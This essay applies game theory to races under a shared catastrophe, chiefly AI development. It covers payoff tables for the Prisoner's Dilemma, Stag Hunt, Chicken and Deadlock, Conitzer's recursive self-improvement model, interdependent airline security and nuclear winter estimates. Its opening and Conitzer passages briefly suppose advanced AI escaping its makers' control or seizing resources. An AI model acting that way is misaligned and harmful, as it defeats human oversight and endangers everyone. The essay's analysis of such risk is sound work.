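# Taking part in a race when a catastrophe would fall on everyone

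## What is a race with a shared catastrophe?

Suppose two companies are building the same kind of advanced AI system. Whichever finishes first will take most of the market, and the other will get little. Either system might also escape its makers' control and bring down the power grids, banks and communications that both companies rely on. Both companies would then fail, regardless of which had been ahead, and people on other continents who had never heard of either would lose their savings and electricity.

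A race here is a competition in which whoever is first, or ahead, gets a prize that the others do not fully share. A shared catastrophe is a loss that falls on every actor, including those that stayed out of the race, no matter who caused it. A nuclear war that ruined harvests worldwide would be one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes contests of this kind that offer a large prize for the winner alone, and treats the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most kinds of human mental work) as the sharpest example.

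The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Their paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, begins with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in September 2026 publicly called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. One obstacle, they note, is that a firm may expect its competitor to keep going if it slows down alone.

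### Losing, private loss and shared catastrophe

Losing the race means somebody else gets the prize. This can be very bad for the loser, particularly if the prize is military power, but the harm comes from the rival's success. A private loss falls only on the actor whose own project fails, as when a firm rushes out a product that breaks and the firm alone bears the loss. A shared catastrophe also comes from a project going wrong, but the damage reaches everyone.

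These are easy to confuse because all of them are called "risk". The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is a clear example of private loss. Participants played in pairs as competing developers. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step along the track, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Every Unsafe choice raised the player's own probability of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Only a player who had won or tied could suffer the setback, and it did not affect the opponent's earnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) runs the same race with language models and keeps the private setback.

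Someone who fears only a private loss can avoid it completely by staying out of the race. So these experiments are evidence of how people and models behave under competitive pressure, but not direct evidence of how anyone would behave if a rival's accident also hurt them.

Political arguments about AI often weigh losing the race against the shared catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who reasons this way accepts a chance of catastrophe for everyone, including the rival and the official's own country, to avoid losing to the rival. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad and how likely each outcome is, and the rival's victory isn't necessarily the worst outcome.

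### Whether to take part, and how carefully

An actor in such a situation can take part or abstain from developing or deploying the risky technology. If it takes part, it also has to decide how much care to take, including how long to test, how much to spend on safety, and how much speed to give up.

Some models cover only the decision to take part. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) imagines two players who each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one again. Conitzer acknowledges that the button is a simplification, since real development may have no such sharp moment, but he adds that people could create one by defining a clear red line. Other models are about how much care the players take. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda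 and Polborn (2026), firms divide their effort between speed and safety. The Safe and Unsafe moves in the experiment above are also choices about care, because both players are in the race from the first round to the last.

Fudenberg and Koh model a firm's choice as a single speed, from zero to full. Zero is a pause, in which the firm abstains for a limited time, keeps the capabilities it has and can resume whenever it likes. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately if existing systems are already ahead of what safety research can handle, because those systems keep producing risk until the research catches up.

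The distinction between how much care developers take and whether they take part matters when people propose remedies. A rule that makes every developer test for longer changes how much care they take but may not change how many developers there are, while a ban changes who takes part. A company that says it must race "responsibly" has addressed how much care to take, but not why it should race at all.

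### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a compact way to describe such situations. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for an actor, counting everything the actor cares about. When the outcome is uncertain, the payoff is the average of the possible outcomes' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 40 percent chance of losing 10 points counts as an expected loss of 4.

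This example uses two firms, A and B, and invented numbers. Each firm expects to gain 3 points from running its own project, and for simplicity that gain stays the same if the rival runs one too. Each project has a 40 percent chance of an accident that takes 10 points from every party, so it does 4 points of expected damage to each firm. The example also assumes that the damage from two projects adds up, which need not be true. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

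| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A races | −1, −4 | −5, −5 |

If one firm races alone, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, and the firm that held back still gets −4. If both race, each gets 3 − 8 = −5.

A best reply is the choice that gives an actor the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by racing. If B races, A gets −4 by holding back and −5 by racing. Holding back is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is A's best reply whatever B does. A set of choices is an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, if no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both firms to hold back.

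The possibility of a shared catastrophe therefore doesn't by itself create a dilemma. With these numbers, the danger to a firm that races is larger than its gain, so two firms that understood the table would leave the technology alone. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, calls this pattern No Conflict.

The table also leaves out bystanders, who lose 4 points for every project that runs, just as the firms do. Their losses count only as far as A or B cares about them. Fudenberg and Koh deliberately make the same simplification by assuming that firms care only about profit. They point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to the harm done to society.

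### Four standard games

If the payoffs change, the firms may be in a different game. Four such games often come up in arguments about races, and the same four outcomes are ranked differently in each. The usual letters for the payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), are T (temptation) for racing while the other holds back, R (reward) for mutual restraint, P (punishment) for mutual racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) for holding back while the other races. Only the order of the payoffs matters here, so in the tables below 4 marks an actor's best outcome and 1 its worst.

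The **Prisoner's Dilemma** has the order T > R > P > S.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the prediction is that both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story Albert Tucker told to explain the game. A prosecutor offers two prisoners a deal under which each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Cobben and colleagues describe a more recent version with two rival states and autonomous weapons. Each state most wants to be the only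 one to build them and most fears being the only one to accept limits, but both would be better off under equal limits than if both built the weapons.

In the **Stag Hunt** the order is R > T ≥ P > S, where the middle sign allows a tie.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

When a race is a Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome and neither side has any reason to cheat on it, but holding back alone is the worst outcome. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both turn up, and a hunter who doubts the other will go after a rabbit. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and each side is predicted to do whatever it expects the other to do. A perfectly trustworthy promise from B to hold back would therefore be enough to stop A from racing, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would only make A more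 comfortable about racing.

**Chicken** takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoff order is T > R > S > P, so mutual racing is now the worst outcome for both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, each side's best reply is to do the opposite of the other, so the theory predicts that one races and the other gives way, but not which. In another equilibrium, both choose at random and sometimes crash. Chicken fits nuclear brinkmanship well, because the disaster there comes from both sides refusing to yield. It fits less well where a single project can cause the catastrophe even with no rival close to it.

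The last of the four, **Deadlock**, is the least famous. Its order is T > P > R > S.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In a Deadlock, both sides are predicted to race, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both prefer this to mutual restraint, so they would not want a treaty. The two games look the same from outside, since both actors race at full speed in each. Only the actors' preferences differ, which is one reason it's hard to tell from behavior alone whether racers feel trapped.

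People who agree that there is an AI race often disagree about which of these games it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that it depends on how likely disaster is and how bad it would be compared with how good it would be to win. Cobben and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they used a language model to go through a public register of AI risks. The model identified 604 risks that involved several actors with interacting choices, and on average it matched each one to about three different games. They had told it to be generous about fit, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but I would not expect a stricter reading to leave one game per risk.

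### What "cannot be excluded" means

People often say that a catastrophe "cannot be excluded". This means that nobody can show the probability is zero, and that informed people disagree about how high the probability is. It doesn't mean that the catastrophe is likely. The risk also differs from that in a lottery or a card game, where everyone can work out the same odds.

The development of the atomic bomb is a useful comparison because there was a serious fear that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. The forum post recounts that the developers calculated the probability before the first test and found that it was small. They could do this because they had a physical theory that applied to the question.

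Conitzer doubts that anything comparable exists for recursive self-improvement. In October 2026, at an event organized by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. The suggestions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied because the members had different scenarios in mind. This is one person's account of one meeting, and the people there were mostly skeptical to begin with. But the heads of the leading AI companies don't give a common figure for the probability of disaster either. According to the forum post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

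Such disagreement directly affects the payoffs. If the invented firms A and B believed each project had a 10 percent chance of an accident instead of 40, and nothing else changed, they would be in a Deadlock and would both want to race. The question is when an actor who would suffer the catastrophe either way does better by joining the race than by staying out, and what could change the answer.

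## Why does staying out not protect the actor who stays out?

In the invented example of two firms, the firm that held back while its rival raced still lost 4 points, all from the rival's project. Conitzer's model of recursive self-improvement includes the same kind of payoff. He sets the benefit of running the process at 1 and the expected damage to each player from one process at r. A player who abstains while the other goes ahead gets −r, the damage without the benefit.

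An actor that stays out avoids the risk from its own project but is still exposed to the risk from everyone else's. In most technology races, though, each competitor bears only its own losses, so one that waits is safe from a rival's mistake and may learn from it. In economic models of such races, all the rivals may hold back if the technology is risky enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with the race to artificial general intelligence, where the second mover also suffers if the first mover's system fails. The paper concludes that waiting then has effectively no value. I think this is too strong as a general claim, because it assumes that the second mover's actions don't affect the probability of ruin. Whether that is true depends on how the racers' risks combine.

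### How the risks of several racers combine

Suppose five laboratories are racing, each has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, and the catastrophe is equally bad however many of them cause it.

If each of the five projects has an independent 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the probability that all five go well is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 41 percent. With n racers who each have an independent probability p of causing the catastrophe, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one of the five laboratories withdraws, the chance falls to 34 percent. That laboratory has given up the prize and reduced its own risk by less than 7 percentage points.

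| Racers | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if one withdraws | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 34.4% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 61.3% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 1.4 |

An actor gains less from staying out when the other racers are more dangerous, because its own project's failure would only matter if none of the others failed. If n projects each have a chance p of causing the catastrophe, one withdrawal lowers the total risk by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the withdrawn project alone would have caused it. This effect nearly disappears when the risks are tiny. If each of five projects had a one in a thousand chance of disaster, one withdrawal would remove almost exactly a fifth of the total risk, but the actor that withdrew would still face the other four fifths.

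A reduction of 6.6 points is still very valuable if the catastrophe would kill billions of people. But a self-interested laboratory has less reason to stay out, because it alone gives up the prize while everyone shares the benefit.

The risks may instead have a common cause. Conitzer considers the extreme case in which recursive self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. If there is a 10 percent chance that it always does, the risk is 10 percent whether one actor attempts it or five do. An actor who withdraws therefore lowers the risk only if no one else is still racing.

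Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who rent the two halves of a house. The builders worked carelessly and may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles, and if the materials are flammable, a candle in either half will burn down the whole house. A tenant who gives up candles while the neighbor keeps lighting them is just as likely to lose everything as if both lit them. Conitzer has to assume that the people always escape the fire, because otherwise a tenant with such a neighbor would move out. He points out that nobody can move out in the case of recursive self-improvement.

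He suspects that the risks are usually somewhere between independent and fully common in cause. This seems right to me for AI developers, who use similar methods and could all have the same flaw in their systems, but who can also make mistakes of their own. The added-risk share, a, measures this as the fraction of a second racer's risk that adds to the first's, so the expected damage to each actor from two projects is (1 + a)r. The share is 1 if the risks add up fully, as in the example of the two firms, and 0 if they have a fully common cause. For two independent projects with a 10 percent risk each, it is 0.9, because their combined risk is 19 percent rather than 20.

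The risks combine differently again if only the winner's project is dangerous, perhaps because the first finished system ends the race. The total risk is then the average of the racers' individual risks, weighted by their chances of winning. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 5 percent risk of disaster, a careless one has 20 percent, and they are equally likely to win. The total risk is 12.5 percent. It falls to 5 percent if the careless laboratory withdraws but rises to 20 percent if the careful one does, so the careful laboratory makes itself less safe by staying out.

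But a withdrawal may also change how fast the winner goes. With nobody close behind, the careless laboratory might test for longer and bring its risk down to 10 percent. The careful laboratory's withdrawal would then have reduced the total from 12.5 to 10 percent. So it isn't enough to know that the more careful competitor left. One also has to know how the other reacts to having the field to itself. (An actor who believes it is the careful one can also make a moral case for joining, which is a separate argument.)

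### The airline that screens only its own bags

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bag containing the bomb started in Malta and reached the plane through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline could screen every bag its own passengers checked in and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage to work out how a party's incentive to protect itself changes when its safety also depends on the precautions of others. In the simplest model, each of two airlines can pay c to screen its own bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and screening reduces this to zero. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a probability q that a bomb arrives from there in a transferred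 bag, which nobody has time to check. Either bomb causes a loss of L, and a second bomb adds no damage.

If the other airline screens, an airline faces danger only from its own bags. Screening costs c and avoids an expected loss of pL, so it pays if c < pL.

If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline that does still faces the transferred bags, and its total expected cost is c + qL. An airline that doesn't screen faces pL + (1 − p)qL. The factor 1 − p is there because a transferred bomb only matters if the airline's own bags haven't already destroyed the plane. Screening pays if the first total is below the second:

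c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q).

The condition is now stricter because, with probability q, a bomb from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway, and the money spent on screening would have saved nothing.

Kunreuther and Heal give an example with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, though these probabilities are far higher than any real airline faces. Screening costs 185. It is worth 200 to an airline if the other airline screens, but only 180 if the other doesn't. An airline whose partner screens will therefore pay 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. An airline whose partner doesn't screen has an expected cost of 285 with screening and 280 without, so it doesn't screen. Both airlines can end up with an expected cost of 280, even though each would have paid only 185 if both had screened.

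The difference between 200 and 180 is small, and it stays small with more airlines. With ten airlines, the limit is 180.9 if the other nine don't screen. The difference stays small because a bomb that destroys one airline's plane can't destroy another's.

Kunreuther and Heal point out that a computer virus is different because one infected machine can infect every other machine on the network. For n machines, the limit becomes pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With the same numbers, it falls to about 77 for ten computers and about 1 for fifty, and it approaches zero as the network grows. A shared catastrophe resembles the virus much more than the bomb, because damage to one actor doesn't spare the rest.

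The parallel with abstaining is quite close. An abstainer also gives something up, in this case the prize, and removes only the risk it creates itself. If the prize replaces c, and each project is equally dangerous to everyone, so q equals p, the virus formula becomes pL(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is the loss multiplied by the reduction in risk from one withdrawal when risks are independent. A sole racer with a 10 percent risk would do better to abstain if the prize were worth less than 10 percent of what it would lose in the catastrophe. With four others racing, the prize would have to be worth less than 6.6 percent of that loss.

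The airline model differs from a race in two important ways, however. An airline that screens its bags stays in business, so screening is more like a racer's spending on safety than like dropping out. The model therefore fits the question of how much care to take better than whether to take part. The cost of screening is also the same whatever the other airline does, but the expected gain from racing may depend heavily on who else is racing, because a laboratory that joins four others may have only a small chance of winning the prize.

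Abstaining, like screening, does not protect an actor from what others do. A vaccine, by contrast, protects a person against infection by others, so people have more reason to get one if they expect others to go without.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the best-studied example of harm to non-participants. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered, notes that the research from the 1980s implied that virtually every country would suffer, whether or not it took part in the war.

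The paper *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates that over 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Nobody has observed such a famine, and the figures come from computer models. A climate model estimated how a given amount of soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight, and crop and fishery models estimated the resulting harvests and catches. The researchers then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war, assuming its food stores had run out and there was no international food trade.

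The higher figure for India and Pakistan is based on a war that uses 500 weapons and produces 47 million tonnes of soot. A smaller war between them, with 100 weaker weapons and 5 million tonnes of soot, would leave about 255 million people without food.

The distribution of the losses matters even more here than the totals, because two countries that take no part in the war would lose a much larger share of their food than the two that fight it. In the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, the food supply falls by less than 20 percent in India and Pakistan, the two countries at war. It falls by about 80 percent in China and the United States, because the cooling does most damage to farming at higher latitudes. These percentages cover only the effects of the soot, and the explosions themselves would kill another 164 million people.

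In the largest scenario, with 4,400 weapons, the explosions kill 360 million people and the famine threatens about fifteen times as many. In that scenario, bombs also fall on Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons of their own.

Scientists disagree about whether so much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the famine estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that the fires would produce and spread less soot, with milder results. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, most researchers accept that a large amount of soot at that height would cool the whole planet. Ross observes that those who find severe cooling mostly work at universities and civilian agencies, while their critics mostly work at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. He thinks institutional interests have shaped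 the dispute. They may have, but that doesn't settle how much smoke a burning city produces. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

The National Academies' committee did no modeling of its own. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society, and that it is greatest for the fires and their smoke and for how people would respond. The committee thought a war would probably use about half of an arsenal. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number assumed for the 5 billion figure.

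The death toll also depends heavily on the assumption about trade. In other models, where trade continues and food production adapts quickly on a large scale, the world could avoid many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them. I therefore treat the figures in the billions as what could happen under pessimistic assumptions. The claim that countries outside the war would suffer if enough soot rose is much better supported than any particular death toll.

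Even a nuclear first strike that met no retaliation could ruin the attacker's own harvests by causing a nuclear winter. Some of the scientists who study nuclear winter call this "self-assured destruction".

### When abstaining does protect

Staying out fully protects an actor from a private loss, like the setback in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. It partly protects the actor if racers suffer something on top of the shared loss. A country that stays out of a nuclear war may still go hungry, but it avoids the explosions if nobody attacks it.

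An actor can also be safe because the damage is local. The insurance agent for Heal's apartment building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below, so a neighbor's candles pose little danger to someone eight floors above. Australia is similarly sheltered in the nuclear models. When trade stops, it gets almost half of its calories from wheat, and its wheat harvest holds up fairly well even in the largest war, although it would probably have to take in many refugees from hungrier countries. The harvest holds up because of Australia's climate and crops, and would do so even if the country had nuclear weapons.

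In the remaining case, there is only one racer, and it removes the entire risk by stopping. The last racer left also does so when the risks have a common cause. A leader whose rivals are years behind is in nearly the same position while its lead lasts, because stopping would postpone most of the danger, but it would postpone very little if the rivals were only weeks behind.

### Why exposure is not yet a reason to join

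When others are already racing, an actor can abstain or join, but neither choice makes it safe. It faces the danger from the other racers either way, so that danger alone isn't a reason to prefer one choice over the other. Joining gives the actor a chance at the prize but adds the risk of its own project. The fact that staying out doesn't protect an actor is therefore not enough reason to join, though people often treat it as one.

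The first example, with the two firms, shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. If B races, A is fully exposed to the danger from B's project, but A still does better to stay out because its own project would gain it 3 points and lose it 4.

The result changes if the two projects share a common cause, so that A's project adds no further risk. Joining then gives A 3 − 4 = −1, which is better than the −4 it gets by staying out. But A's reason to join is the 3 points it can gain. If A had no realistic chance of winning anything, it would be just as exposed to the catastrophe and would have no reason to join.

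Readers may also take the argument to mean that joining would make an actor safer. This is possible when only the winner's project is dangerous and the newcomer is more careful than the others. In the other two cases, joining leaves the total risk the same or increases it, just as building nuclear weapons wouldn't protect a country's harvests from nuclear winter.

Such a country could store food or develop cold-tolerant crops, and press the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. Kunreuther and Heal similarly suggest that airlines that screen their bags could announce that they will stop accepting transfers from those that don't. This would keep the dangerous bags off their planes, and it might also push the other airlines to start screening, for fear of losing passengers.

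## When is racing the best reply to a rival who races?

An actor whose rival is already racing has to compare the prize with the danger that its own project would add. Conitzer models this comparison as a game in which a player who starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, and each such process does expected damage r to both players. Because r is an expected loss, it depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, r = 3/2 means the catastrophe would be 15 times as bad as the prize is good.

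Conitzer first assumes that the damage from two processes adds up. A player then gets 1 − r by racing alone, 1 − 2r if both race, −r by holding back while the other races, and 0 if both hold back. He tries three values of r, then returns to the largest and assumes that a second process adds no damage, so each player gets 1 − r when both race. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

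| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, damage adds up | 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | Deadlock |
| r = 3/4, damage adds up | 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| r = 3/2, damage adds up | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −2 | No Conflict |
| r = 3/2, damage doesn't add up | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | Stag Hunt |

With r = 1/4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players like the result. With r = 3/4, racing is still the better choice, because it yields −1/2 instead of −3/4 if the rival races and 1/4 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. But both players end up worse off than if neither had raced. With r = 3/2 and damage that adds up, racing against a rival who races yields −2 instead of −3/2, because racing hurts the racer more than it helps. Conitzer remarks that most people at the FAR.AI event would have put r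 much higher than that.

If a second racer adds no further damage, the same r = 3/2 makes racing the best reply to a racer, because racing yields −1/2 and holding back yields −3/2. So anyone who gives a rival's racing as a reason to race is making a claim about how the risks combine, and estimating the size of the risks can't settle that claim.

The two tenants with candles are playing this Stag Hunt. Even if the danger is great enough that a tenant living alone would never light a candle, both may still light one every evening, since neither gains anything by stopping while the other goes on. Conitzer finds this equilibrium crazy, because the natural starting point is a house without candles. The best explanation he can think of is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny candles that gave off little heat, and now that the shops have only large ones, each still expects the other to light one.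 He suggests that AI developers may have carried over the same expectation from the years when everybody pushed ahead with weaker systems.

### When a second racer adds part of the risk

Conitzer doesn't work out the cases between these two extremes. The extension below covers them using the added-risk share a, so that two racers together do damage (1 + a)r to each player.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
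|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −r |
| Race | 1 − r | 1 − (1 + a)r |

Against a rival who holds back, racing is better if 1 − r > 0, which means r < 1. Against a rival who races, it is better if

1 − (1 + a)r > −r, which simplifies to ar < 1.

The damage from the rival's project is the same whether or not the actor races, so it cancels from the comparison. Racing is therefore the best reply if the damage ar that the actor's own project would add is less than the prize of 1. Both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint if (1 + a)r < 1. Since a lies between 0 and 1, these conditions give four regions.

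| Expected damage r | Game | Racing is the best reply to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + a) | Deadlock: racing is good for both | A racer and an abstainer |
| Between 1/(1 + a) and 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | A racer and an abstainer |
| Between 1 and 1/a | Stag Hunt | A racer only |
| Above 1/a | No Conflict: abstaining is dominant | Neither |

If a second racer adds as much risk as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1, and it is never a Stag Hunt. If the second adds half as much, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. If the second adds a tenth as much (a = 0.1), the Stag Hunt range extends to r = 10. If the second adds no risk, the game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma and is a Stag Hunt for every r above 1.

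When two independent projects each carry a 10 percent risk, a is 0.9 and the game is a Stag Hunt only between r = 1 and r = 1.11. Information about the rival is then of little use, because the same choice is nearly always best whatever the rival does. It is more useful when there are more rivals. If a fifth laboratory joins four others, all with independent risks of 10 percent, it adds only about two thirds of the damage it would do alone, so joining remains a best reply up to r = 1.52.

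An actor that does better by abstaining whatever others do cannot deter them by threatening to race, because the threat is not credible. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two powers pause AI development, and a race begun at the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leading power would rather keep waiting than race in response if its rival broke the agreement. The rival therefore has nothing to fear from being caught, and no amount of monitoring can deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

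### How much trust restraint needs

Let q be the probability that the rival abstains. The actor's own project adds damage r in that case, and ar if the rival races. On average it adds qr + (1 − q)ar, and abstaining is the better bet if this is more than the prize:

r(q + a − qa) > 1.

In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, with r = 3/2 and a = 0, holding back is the better choice when the probability q that the other player holds back is above 2/3. A player who is 60 percent sure that the other will hold back gets −0.6 on average by holding back and −0.5 by racing, so it races. It does this even though both players most prefer that neither races, and it would hold back if it were certain that the other would.

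A player needs much less trust in its rival as the damage grows. With a = 0, it needs to be only a third sure that its rival will hold back if r = 3, and only a tenth sure if r = 10. Added risk also lowers the threshold. With r = 3/2, the threshold is 2/3 if a second racer adds no damage, but 1/3 if it adds half as much as the first. In a Prisoner's Dilemma no amount of trust is enough, because r is below 1 and the factor in brackets is never above 1.

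The order of the payoffs is enough to identify a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, but these thresholds also depend on the payoffs' sizes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the usual case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma and warn readers to attach little weight to the figures beyond their order. Two Stag Hunts with the same order can require very different amounts of trust, so an actor that knows only the order can't tell whether 60 percent is enough.

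Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The formula leaves this out because it treats q as fixed. If an actor's restraint is visible and makes its rival more likely to abstain, restraint is a better choice than the formula implies. But the rival is also estimating how likely the actor is to abstain, and each side's doubts can increase the other's. Students of arms races knew this problem as the Stag Hunt long before anyone applied it to AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma and argue that a race between states to superintelligence has this form.

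### When the abstainer also loses to the winner

Conitzer sets the benefit of a rival's process at 0, noting that one could argue for a positive or negative number without changing his argument. This is right as long as the rival's success affects an actor equally whether or not the actor raced, because the amount then cancels when the actor compares its two choices. The amount can still change whether the players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. If r is 1/4 and the other side's success lowers each player's payoff by 0.6, mutual racing gives each player −0.1 instead of 1/2, and the Deadlock becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

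A loss that falls only on an abstainer whose rival wins has a different effect. It might be conquest, or permanent exclusion from a market. If this loss is d, holding back against a racer pays −r − d, and racing is the better reply if

ar < 1 + d.

The game is now a Stag Hunt up to r = (1 + d)/a instead of 1/a. With Conitzer's r = 3/2 and damage that adds up, abstaining was dominant. If d is 1, racing against a racer still yields −2, but abstaining now yields −5/2. A player who would have abstained whatever the rival did will now race if it expects the rival to race.

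However, the condition for racing against an abstainer is still r < 1. Fear of defeat doesn't make an actor want to race alone, so an agreement that both sides believed in could still hold. It would need more trust, since abstaining is now better only if r(q + a − qa) > 1 + (1 − q)d. With r = 3/2, a = 0 and d = 1, an actor must be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will abstain, compared with 67 percent without the fear of defeat.

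*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* arrives at the same boundary with different assumptions. If winning with a safe system is worth 1 and doom costs D, a lone racer with a probability p of doom has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − pD, which is zero at p = 1/(1 + D). Below that probability the race is usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above it a Stag Hunt. The boundary is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. That would follow only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

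Some people may well have such preferences. One reader objected in the comments that an aging leader who expects advanced AI to extend life indefinitely could value winning about as much as they fear a catastrophe. That leader's boundary would be near 50 percent, while an official who cared mainly about a country's survival could put it near 1 percent, even if the two agreed about the danger.

Conitzer's game also lets both racers collect the full prize, which is impossible in most races. Suppose two racers each have an even chance of winning it, and losing the race brings no extra loss. The expected prize from racing against a racer is then only 1/2, so racing is the best reply only if ar < 1/2. With r = 3/4 and damage that adds up, mutual racing gives each racer −1, while holding back alone gives −3/4. This turns Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of Chicken, in which the best reply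 to a racer is to give way. If losing is as bad as winning is good, and a racer who comes second suffers this loss as much as an abstainer does, the condition returns to ar < 1 and the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A fixed cost for any number of racers

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a Rand Corporation report, model two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, so they choose only how much care to take. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country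 accelerates, both lose c because of the catastrophic risk.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x, which gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the two equilibria of a Stag Hunt. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4 (invented numbers), the gain is 2, so a cost of 1 gives a Prisoner's Dilemma and a cost of 3 gives a Stag Hunt. Deadlock can't occur, because if both countries accelerate, their chances stay the same and each loses c.

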